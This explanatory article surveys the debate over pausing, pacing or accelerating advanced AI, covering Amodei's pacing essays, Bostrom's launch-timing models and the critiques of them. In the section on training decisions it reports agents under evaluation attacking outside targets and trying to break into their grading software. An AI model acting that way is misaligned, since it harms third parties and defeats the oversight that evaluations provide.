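# How fast to move on advanced AI: the cases for precaution, acceleration and deliberate pacing

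## What is being decided, and the main positions

AI companies, governments, economists and philosophers disagree about how fast to develop advanced AI. The dispute is about systems that may not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at such work. People who expect these systems tend to expect very large benefits from them, including cures for most diseases and much faster economic growth. Many of them also think superintelligence could cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of the value the future could hold. The chance of either outcome is called existential risk. Much of the worry comes from alignment, the unsolved problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

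Calls to pause AI development drew wide attention in 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought then that they made little sense, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he changed his position and called on the industry to slow down. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported that President Trump rejected the idea within days, while the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft supported it. They did not all mean the same thing, since "slowing AI" can refer to at least four separate decisions.

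### Four decisions

The earliest decision is whether to train a more capable system. Once trained, a system can do harm before any customer uses it. Amodei gives the example of a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to break into the software that was grading them. Because the agents were undergoing an evaluation, a rule that covered only commercial release would not have applied to them.

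A company that has trained a system must then decide whether to use it internally to build the next one. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and it comes in degrees. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes the two ends of this range. At one end, AI models help filter data and make chips run more efficiently, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no human intervening or understanding the work. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may soon be able to. The public sees little of the work between these two ends, which may affect the speed of AI progress more than any product launch.

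The decision to release a system gets the most attention. Release gives customers or the public access to the system, which brings most of the benefits but also most of the opportunities for outsiders to misuse it, for instance to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

The last decision is whether to give AI irreversible authority, meaning powers that people could not later take back. These might include command of a country's armed forces or control over how all later AI systems are built. A company could sell a very capable system as an assistant for decades without anyone taking this step. Taking it could lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that can hardly be changed. Some philosophers have proposed a long reflection first, a period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, works out what it values before acting irreversibly.

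Developers can slow down on one of these four decisions without slowing down on the others. In late November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks while continuing its research. In practice, the four decisions also overlap. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that there may be no single moment when anyone "launches" superintelligence, only a gradual series of advances and deployments. He still models a single launch to make the tradeoffs easier to see.

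A pause is a temporary stop to some stage of development or deployment, while a ban is a stop with no set end. Pacing means continuing at a deliberately limited rate so that safety work can keep up. A common worry about pauses is overhang, meaning that unused computing power or better algorithms may build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when development resumes.

### Launch risk, background hazard and whom to count

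Arguments about timing usually compare a danger that comes from launching superintelligence with a danger that comes from not having it.

Launch risk is the one-off probability that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe. People who estimate it do not always mean the same catastrophe. Bostrom means human extinction, and he notes that a misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone, so launch risk by his definition is lower than the probability of misalignment. Someone who also counts a permanent loss of human control will give a higher estimate, even with the same beliefs about the technology.

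Background hazard is the yearly chance of disaster before superintelligence is launched. For an individual, the disaster is death from any cause. Bostrom sets this hazard at 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to an average of forty remaining years of life. For civilisation, the disaster is a global catastrophe from a source other than superintelligence, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and the yearly chance is far smaller. Unlike launch risk, background hazard accumulates over time, so a person who faces 2.5 percent a year has about a 22 percent chance of dying within ten years.

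The rate of safety progress might justify waiting. This rate is the proportion by which launch risk falls with each further year of safety work. If launch risk is 20 percent and the rate is 10 percent a year, the risk falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. The reduction in percentage points shrinks each year even though the rate stays the same.

Which background hazard matters most depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and a long delay is terrible because most of them would die of age and disease while they waited. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist in the future. The deaths of people now alive still matter, but they weigh little against the possible loss of every later generation,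 so the hazard to civilisation matters most.

### The positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the most restrictive position. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want an international treaty of unlimited duration to ban it, and on the book's website, under *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they accept that signatories might have to use military force to enforce it. But they also write there that eighty years of delay might be enough, and Bostrom reads them as in favour of eventually building superintelligence.

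The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China. Its goal is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Both positions are forms of the precautionary view, which holds that development should wait until there is good evidence that it is safe.

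Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and calls for paced development under mandatory rules. Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he reaches this conclusion only from a person-affecting view. He leaves analysis from an impersonal view to later work and declines to draw policy recommendations from his models.

Accelerationists argue that advanced AI should come sooner because delay does more harm than it prevents. The investor Marc Andreessen made this case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he published on the website of his firm, a16z, in October 2023. He equates growth with progress, and Fortune (2023) quotes his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Effective accelerationism, an online movement, also recommends speeding up, but bases its argument on thermodynamics in *Notes on e/acc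 principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022).

The table lists each position's recommendation for each decision. Entries marked "Implied" follow from the rest of a position whose holders make no separate recommendation on that decision.

| Position | Who holds it | Training a more capable system | Using it to build the next one | Releasing it | Giving it irreversible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
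| Ban until proven safe | Yudkowsky and Soares | Forbid worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure for it | Forbid, along with other research into better algorithms (implied) | Forbid (implied) | Forbid (implied) |
| Pause now and negotiate | AI Futures Project, as set out by Lifland | Stop as soon as possible and seek an international deal; if talks fail, resume slowly | Stop; if work resumes, limit the computing power that goes into AI research | Let government block unsafe releases | Refuse until there is high confidence in safety (implied) |
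| Paced development | Amodei | Continue after a risk assessment; let government block dangerous runs | Allow after a waiting period; never without human involvement | Allow after mandatory testing; let government block | Refuse while humans cannot oversee the system (implied) |
| Fast development, late pause | Bostrom, counting only people now alive | Move quickly to AGI capability | Use the system to speed up safety work | Hold back for months or a few years, then deploy | Wait for the end of the same pause (implied) |
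| General acceleration | Andreessen of a16z; effective accelerationists such as Jezos and bayeslord | Speed up | Speed up (implied) | Speed up | No separate limit |

The column on irreversible authority is almost entirely inference, because most public proposals cover training, internal use and release. They leave open what people should eventually hand over to AI, when, and who should decide.

Many participants do not fit neatly into one row. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. It resembles the Yudkowsky and Soares ban, but it would be a national law and does not aim to build the technology eventually. Trump opposes a slowdown mainly because he wants to keep the American lead over China, a different reason from Andreessen's.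 Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that the entrepreneur Jack Dorsey supports independent evaluation of AI systems but opposes limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves. The investor Michael Burry doubts the motives of the companies that ask for a slowdown, since it would hold back their competitors.

### Why the same estimate of risk can lead to different timing

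These people disagree partly because some think superintelligence is more dangerous than others do. Yudkowsky and Soares regard catastrophe as close to certain, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. But people who agree exactly on launch risk can still disagree about when to launch, as an example with invented numbers shows.

People who expect faster progress in safety research can have more reason to delay launching superintelligence. Suppose two people put the risk of a launch today at 20 percent, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year they wait. If the launch happens today, each has an 80 percent chance of living through a successful one. The optimist thinks safety work halves the launch risk every year, bringing it to 5 percent after two years. Waiting two years would then raise the optimist's chance of seeing a successful launch to about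 90 percent, after allowing for the chance of dying in the meantime. The pessimist thinks safety work cuts the risk by only 2 percent a year, so the same wait would lower the pessimist's chance to about 77 percent.

Now suppose the pessimist adopts an impersonal view, and puts the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from other causes at 0.1 percent a year. The pessimist then cares about the chance that civilisation reaches a successful launch, and waiting two years raises it from 80 percent to about 80.6 percent. The gain is small, but it reverses the advice, even though the pessimist's opinion of the technology has not changed.

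People therefore disagree about two separate questions, which people to count and how fast safety improves. The second also divides people who want broadly similar things. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years.

People also disagree about how to decide when the probabilities are unknown. Both people in the example had exact probabilities, but nobody has those for superintelligence. Some conclude that whoever wants to proceed must first show that it is safe. Others think that whoever wants to stop a useful technology must first show that it is dangerous. Both sides can appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, because nobody can undo a catastrophic launch, and Bostrom warns that a pause might also become a permanent ban.

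People also disagree about who may inherit the future. Most of the debate rests on the assumption that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. But some people think humans could have worthy successors in digital minds, which are AI systems with experiences or interests that matter morally. Some outcomes that others call extinction may seem less bad to them, and worse to people who expect AI systems to have no experiences at all.

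The remaining source of disagreement is what rivals will do. A country or company that would wait if everyone else did may still race if it expects others to go ahead. People often mix this reason for speed with the others. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz separates three objections in Amodei's case against a pause: authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits of AI are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. If Amodei said yes, his objection would be about China and other competitors, and a verifiable treaty might remove it. If he said no, his case would depend on the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

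## What delay costs people alive today

People who want superintelligence soon often start with the number of people who will die before it arrives. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. Superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, especially if it could halt or reverse ageing.

Andreessen makes a short version of this argument in his 2023 manifesto. He writes that medicine is primitive compared with what human and machine intelligence could achieve together, and he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He considers it a form of murder when people die because someone prevented a life-saving AI system from existing. He does not weigh these deaths against the chance that AI itself kills people, because he regards talk of existential risk as part of a long campaign against technology. He also does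 not distinguish superintelligence from more ordinary systems. Better driving software could prevent car crashes without superintelligence, so a government could allow that software and still hold back the training of more capable systems.

Bostrom starts from the same deaths but allows for the possibility that superintelligence kills everyone. He answers Yudkowsky and Soares by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. The heart patient might die in surgery, but without it a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. Whether to operate, and when, depends on the size of the two risks and on whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

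### Launching now or never

Bostrom's first model compares only two options, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. His background hazard implies that without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. This is roughly global life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30.

He assumes that if a launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faced that rate for life would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007). Lifespans would vary widely, and half of all people would die within about 970 years, mostly from accidents and other external causes.

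Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives a life expectancy of (1 − x)·1400 years, and it beats never launching if

(1 − x)·1400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%.

The general form also allows for life to get better. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. A person with a constant yearly chance of death m lives for 1/m years on average. Launching therefore raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if (1 − x)·q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, or

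x < 1 − q₀·m₁/(q₁·m₀).

If life after launch is twice as good as life now, the break-even risk rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. The break-even risk depends much more on how long people would live. If success raised people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the break-even risk would be 33 percent with no change in quality of life and 67 percent if life became twice as good.

The model does not show that a 97 percent risk of extinction is acceptable. It compares an immediate launch with no launch ever, and someone who preferred the launch to never launching might still much rather wait ten years for better odds. It also treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as a life of 40, which few people would do if their own lives were at stake. When a reader of the paper took the figure as a recommendation, Bostrom replied that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading,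 and that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy under its assumptions.

### How long to wait

The next model allows for a delay, during which safety researchers reduce the launch risk but people continue to die. Suppose the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a proportional rate k, so that after t years it is p₀·e^(−kt). The best time to launch is when one more year of waiting would do as much harm as good.

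In one more year, launch risk falls by about kP. A successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years of life, so this safety gain is worth kP/m₁ years. People who wait also get to live through the year itself, which adds one more. On the other side, each person has a chance m₀ of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have been worth (1 − P)/m₁ years to them. The gains equal the loss when

kP/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − P)/m₁.

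Multiplying both sides by m₁ and collecting the terms in P gives the risk at which to launch:

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

While launch risk is above P*, waiting raises life expectancy. Once it is at or below P*, further waiting lowers it.

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1400 and k = 0.1, the numerator is about 0.0243 and the denominator is 0.125, so P* is about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years, to fall to that level. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait. Even so, waiting raises a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50 to about 64 percent, and their life expectancy from 700 to about 900 years.

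Bostrom reaches the same rule by calculus in an appendix. He writes life expectancy as a function of the launch date, finds where its slope is zero, and obtains

t* = (1/r)·ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)),

where r is the rate called k above. The expression is the time that a risk of p₀ takes to fall to P*. His table gives 9.4 years for the worked example instead of 9.5, because he assumes that risk falls by exactly 10 percent over each full year, which makes r about 0.105.

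The table below gives a selection of Bostrom's waiting times, with one correction. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, he printed 14.3 years. A reader who recalculated the table found that the figure should be about 31.4, which matches the formula.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
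| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress lead to an early launch. If researchers can cut the risk by 90 percent a year, launching becomes the better choice once the risk falls to about 1 percent (P*), which takes less than two years from a starting risk of 50 percent. If they can cut it by only 1 percent a year, P* is about 69 percent. A starting risk of 50 percent is already below that level, so waiting would let many people die for a trivial gain in safety. From the same starting risk, waiting becomes worthwhile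 when the risk falls by a little over 2 percent a year. The longest wait, about 9.6 years, comes when it falls by about 8 percent a year.

The launch threshold P* does not depend on the starting risk. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, a world that starts at 95 percent risk waits longer than one that starts at 50 percent, but both launch at a risk of about 19 percent. Following the rule therefore means launching with almost a one in five chance of killing everyone, even after years of safety work. More delay would lower the risk, but for the average person now alive, the extra safety would not make up for the growing chance of dying before the launch.

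Another reader worried that the launch might never come, because people who recalculated every year, counting only those then alive, might get the same advice each time to wait three years. In the model, launch risk falls as time passes, so the recommended wait shortens by about a year each year. The launch could keep being postponed if safety work stalled or if the people in charge kept changing their minds.

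### Discounting, quality of life and caution

The basic timing model gives a year of life in the thirtieth century the same value as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom applies a discount rate, usually 3 percent a year, which makes a year of life count for less the later it is lived. The rate does not reflect the risk of dying first, because the model already includes that.

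Discounting makes the prize from a launch far smaller. At 3 percent a year, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 years of life today, and an average of 40 more years is worth about 18. The long life is then less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one instead of 35 times. The break-even risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 to about 44 percent. In the timing model, discounting at a rate ρ changes the launch threshold to

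P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k),

so a planner should hold out for a safer launch.

A higher quality of life after launch mostly has the opposite effect and favors launching sooner, because people lose more with each year of delay. But this effect is limited, because a better future also gives people more to lose if the launch kills them. With 3 percent discounting and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk, the launch threshold never rises above about 34 percent, however good life might become. If the risk started at 50 percent, the planner would still wait about three and a half years.

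Discounting the future more heavily can bring the launch forward if it improves quality of life enough. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality of life stays the same. If life after launch is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life.

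Bostrom's last adjustment accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He represents this reluctance by valuing x years of life in proportion to x^(1−γ), where a larger γ means more caution. Health economists usually estimate the exponent at between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom uses 0.74, so γ is 0.26.

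This caution is fairly mild. Someone with γ = 0.26 would turn down the coin toss but accept a gamble to double their remaining life if the chance of winning were above about 60 percent. In the now-or-never model without discounting, this caution lowers the break-even risk only from 97 to about 93 percent. Nobody has had to choose between lives of several centuries, so it is hard to know whether estimates from health economics apply to such choices.

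The next table adds these adjustments one at a time, so that the final column includes all three.

| Risk today and yearly fall | Life-years only | With 3% discounting | Life after launch also twice as good | Caution of γ = 0.26 also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
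| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, falling 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that the adjustments change the launch date but that most waits should still be modest. This holds if safety improves quickly. If researchers halve the risk every year, starting from a 50 percent risk, the recommended wait stays between three and four years whatever people think about the distant future. The conclusion holds much less well if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year. A 3 percent discount rate then changes the recommendation from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, and a belief that life will become twice as good changes it back. The speed of safety research therefore affects both the length of the wait and how much it depends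 on people's values. His more elaborate models, in which safety improves fastest once a finished system exists, usually lead to a short pause near the end.

### Old and young, sick and healthy

These results are for an average person, but the same formula gives different people different best launch dates. If launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a 20-year-old who expects to live another 60 years has a launch threshold of about 14 percent and should want to wait 13 years. An 80-year-old with eight years left has a threshold of 55 percent and should want a launch today. If the world waited 13 years, only about one in five people with the 80-year-old's life expectancy would still be alive. A patient with two years to live should accept a risk of up to 83 percent.

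How long a person should wait for a launch also depends on their quality of life. Among people with the same life expectancy, those who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. In Bostrom's calculations with 3 percent discounting and the same starting risk of 50 percent, someone whose life would become twice as good should wait 6.7 years, while someone whose life would become ten times as good should wait only 4.1.

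These figures reflect only self-interest, and people's actual wishes may differ. An old woman might prefer a later date for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom accepts this but points out that young people might want an earlier date for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

He then argues that prioritarianism, the view that society should give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, favors an earlier launch, because many of the worst-off are poor, old or ill and would benefit from it. Although people in poor countries are younger on average, they also die younger, and he finds that on average they have fewer years left in which to benefit than people in rich countries.

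The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Counting people with few years left as worse off favours the old and an early launch, while counting people who have lived fewer years as worse off favours the young and a later one. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived should count against a person. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He does not think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less. The total length of a life seems to him a better measure. In rich countries, this measure also favours an earlier launch, because medical progress will probably give today's young people longer lives than today's old people. He is not sure which timing it favours in poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

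The most serious challenge is the view that about 70 years make a full life. On this view, dying at 20 is bad but dying at 85 is not especially bad, so the young have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom agrees that people who hold this view should want a significantly later date. He thinks they are confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health during the rest. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it does not settle whether a society should risk a child's life to extend theirs.

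Giving priority to the worst-off can also be a reason for delay. If a launch fails and kills everyone, a five-year-old who dies that day will have had one of the shortest lives of anyone now alive. Someone who gives extra weight to whoever ends up worst off would therefore be especially concerned about failed launches. Bostrom's argument works better if priority goes to people who are badly off before the launch than if it goes to those who are badly off after it.

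### Children, future people and the survival of humanity

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom says that Bostrom was a major influence on his views about AI, and that Bostrom's paper shocked him. He finds its case for speed abhorrent. He objects that it covers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped found the view that future generations matter enormously. He also complains that it measures people's well-being instead of what they want, and doesn't address their consent.

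Bostrom announces that he will adopt a person-affecting view. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer any protest at his conclusions by saying that he merely worked out what one ethical view implies. Haggstrom thinks that an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if AI might kill everyone before he publishes the rest. Haggstrom also fears that policymakers will take the paper as a guide.

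He overstates one point when he writes that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a risk as high as 95 percent. In the timing models, this happens only if there is no discounting and safety research makes no progress. With 3 percent discounting and no change in quality of life, the recommendation for the same case is never to launch.

His point about preferences is harder to answer. He predicts that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but if he is right, the caution in Bostrom's model is far too weak. For someone to turn down a 1 percent risk of death in return for 1,400 years instead of 40, γ would have to be about 0.997 instead of 0.26. At that level, extra centuries have almost no value. A more natural explanation is that such people care about things other than the length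 of their lives.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, listed some of those things when Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum that discusses AI risk. People want their children to be happy, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they can understand. A calculation based on the number and quality of life-years leaves these wishes out. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, whatever caveats it contained.

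Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own overall view. He studied it because it might be one part of a better view, and because ethics may be complicated enough that it can help to analyse one element at a time. He said his remarks on relatives had already covered children. He agreed that many people want humanity to survive, but thought this wish belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had postponed. On whether people would understand the world, he said that most people already cannot explain the devices they use, and that AI might help by giving better explanations. He accepted that people might misuse the paper.

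Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the choice of ethical view decided the answer in advance. If only people now alive count, and only AI can let them live for centuries, then of course they should gamble on AI. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. The now-or-never model does imply this, because under it any gamble on 1,400 years of life is worth taking if the chance of success is above 3 percent. Earlier generations that took such gambles would probably have left no descendants.

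Bostrom answered that a view that counts only existing people is closer to political practice than one that counts all possible people equally, because governments spend far more on present citizens than on people in the distant future, and sometimes leave their descendants with large debts. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He was confident that nearly all politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Another participant doubted that most people care so much about extinction. He cited falling birth rates, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers asked in the plainest way.

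Even modest concern for future generations lengthens the recommended wait, so it may not matter much how strongly people care. One reader re-ran Bostrom's timing model, assuming people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the recommended wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy dropped from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 to about 6 percent. In every case in Bostrom's table, the launch came at least four years later.

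The reader admitted that this method is crude, since it assumes people will give up the full 10 percent however little safety they gain. If safety research makes no progress, they gain nothing. But the exercise does show that, in the original model, delay near the best launch date lowers life expectancy very little. In the same example, waiting three years instead of eight months lowers it by about eight years out of 1,120, or less than 1 percent. Someone who mostly cares about people alive today can therefore accept a few more years of waiting with little loss if they have any other reason to want a safer launch.

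### A deal that kills most people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a deal that kills 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years is then equivalent to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the deal monstrous. The reader argued that the gamble is even worse, because the survivors of the deal could have children and carry on human culture, while a failed gamble would leave nobody.

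In reply, Bostrom repeated that the simplest model leaves out many important considerations, including how benefits are shared. He thought there might be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. The deal would also produce extreme inequality, because some people would die while others gained centuries of life. Choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone the same chance, but the outcomes would still be unequal.

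The reader replied that the timing models have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the basic version is when the risk falls to about 32 percent. The corresponding deal would kill about a third of humanity to extend the lives of the rest.

Bostrom's reply partly explains why the deal seems worse than the gamble, in which nobody prospers at the expense of the dead and nobody sets out to kill. The reply does not address the claim that extinction is worse than the death of most people, and on the person-affecting view it does not need to. The footnote is therefore a problem for anyone who accepts the model's arithmetic but also cares whether humanity continues.

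Other readers pointed out that a launch might lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude for most people to whoever controlled the AI. In the basic model, the worst outcome of a launch is the loss of all remaining years of life. If some failures were worse than that, the acceptable launch risk would be lower, though nobody in the discussion offered a way to estimate by how much.

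### Whether long lives would follow quickly

How much people lose from delay also depends on how much longer they would live after a successful launch, and how soon death rates would fall. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Superintelligence might shorten both steps, but his timing model includes no lag at all, so mortality falls to its new low level on the day of the launch.

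A lag between launch and the fall in death rates matters little if people value all years equally. If death rates stayed the same for 20 years after launch and then fell as Bostrom assumes, the launch threshold in the worked example would still be about 19 percent and the wait about 9.6 years. The cures would arrive later, but each year of delay before launch would still postpone them by another year. With 3 percent discounting, the lag matters a great deal because the benefit is then both distant and small. The wait rises from 11.3 to about 18.5 years, and the break-even risk in the now-or-never model falls from 44 to about 21 percent.

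The length of the wait also depends heavily on how much lifespan people would gain. If successful superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the launch threshold in the undiscounted example would fall from a 19 percent risk to about 7 percent. A world that started at 50 percent risk would then wait about 20 years, and one that started at 20 percent would wait 11 years instead of launching almost at once.

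One reader asked why the model gives everyone the longer life. Rich people or powerful countries might keep the treatments for themselves, or poor countries might receive them decades later. Bostrom's paper does not cover who would benefit most. Averages can hide unequal access, because a few extremely long lives raise the average. Someone who expected never to receive the treatments would face the same risk of dying at launch but gain no extra years.

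Bostrom agreed with readers that he had chosen the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Some readers thought a successful launch would lead to far longer lives, and asked whether assuming a million or a billion years would always favour launching at once. He replied that it would not in his fuller models, because discounting and caution limit the value of the extra years.

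Some readers also thought he had neglected other ways to save people alive today. Medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, and cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, might let some of them wait for a safer launch. One reader complained that he treats medical progress as a side case and never estimates its probability, though the rest of the paper relies on the claim that people will otherwise die.

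Bostrom agreed that progress in either preserving people or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thought preservation methods might already be good enough, but that hardly anyone uses them, partly because being frozen would cut a person off from their family and society. Longevity medicine would attract more people but has advanced slowly. He saw some hope that AI could speed it up without becoming superintelligent, and took this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

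In his paper's example of such a breakthrough, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Most people could expect to live to see a much safer launch, so the prospect of the treatment would justify a longer delay even before anyone had received it.

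## What delay and haste cost when the whole future counts

Bostrom's 2026 calculations count only people who already exist. On an impersonal view, the main concern is whether later generations will exist at all, because they could vastly outnumber people alive today.

### Lives lost per second of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument for speed. Stars give off energy that nobody uses, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support worthwhile lives. For every year that humanity delays settling space, fewer of these lives will ever exist.

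To estimate how many lives delay would prevent, Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. With technology that engineers have only outlined, the energy of each star might power 10^42 computing operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so the supercluster could run about 10^38 simulated human minds at a time. If each lived for about a century, a century of delay would mean 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for every second. For readers who doubt that simulations could be people, Bostrom also calculates the loss if each star supported 10^10 biological humans, which would still exceed ten trillion lives a second.

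Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed overwhelmingly important. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, while extinction loses all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the usable future lasts at least a billion years and every year is equally valuable, 1 percent of it is at least 10 million years.

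Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss that extinction would cause, as the online reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out. In Bostrom's title, the phrase refers to the loss from delay, which he thinks is smaller than the loss from extinction.

The exchange rate between risk and delay depends on giving distant years almost as much weight as near ones. Someone who discounts the future at 0.1 percent a year values an endless future at about 1,000 present years, so they would accept only about ten years of delay to cut the risk by one percentage point. At 1 percent a year, they would accept about one year. Bostrom says his argument can accommodate some discounting, but a figure in the millions of years requires a rate very close to zero.

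The 2003 paper also anticipates his later work on people now alive. It concludes that someone who counts all possible lives should always choose safety over speed when they conflict, while someone who counts only existing people has to balance the two, because those people may die of old age before the benefits arrive.

### When to launch for the sake of every generation

Unlike Bostrom's exchange rate, a short model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom calls "minimalist", gives a launch date. It adds the risk that civilisation will destroy itself while it waits, which is separate from the loss of unused starlight.

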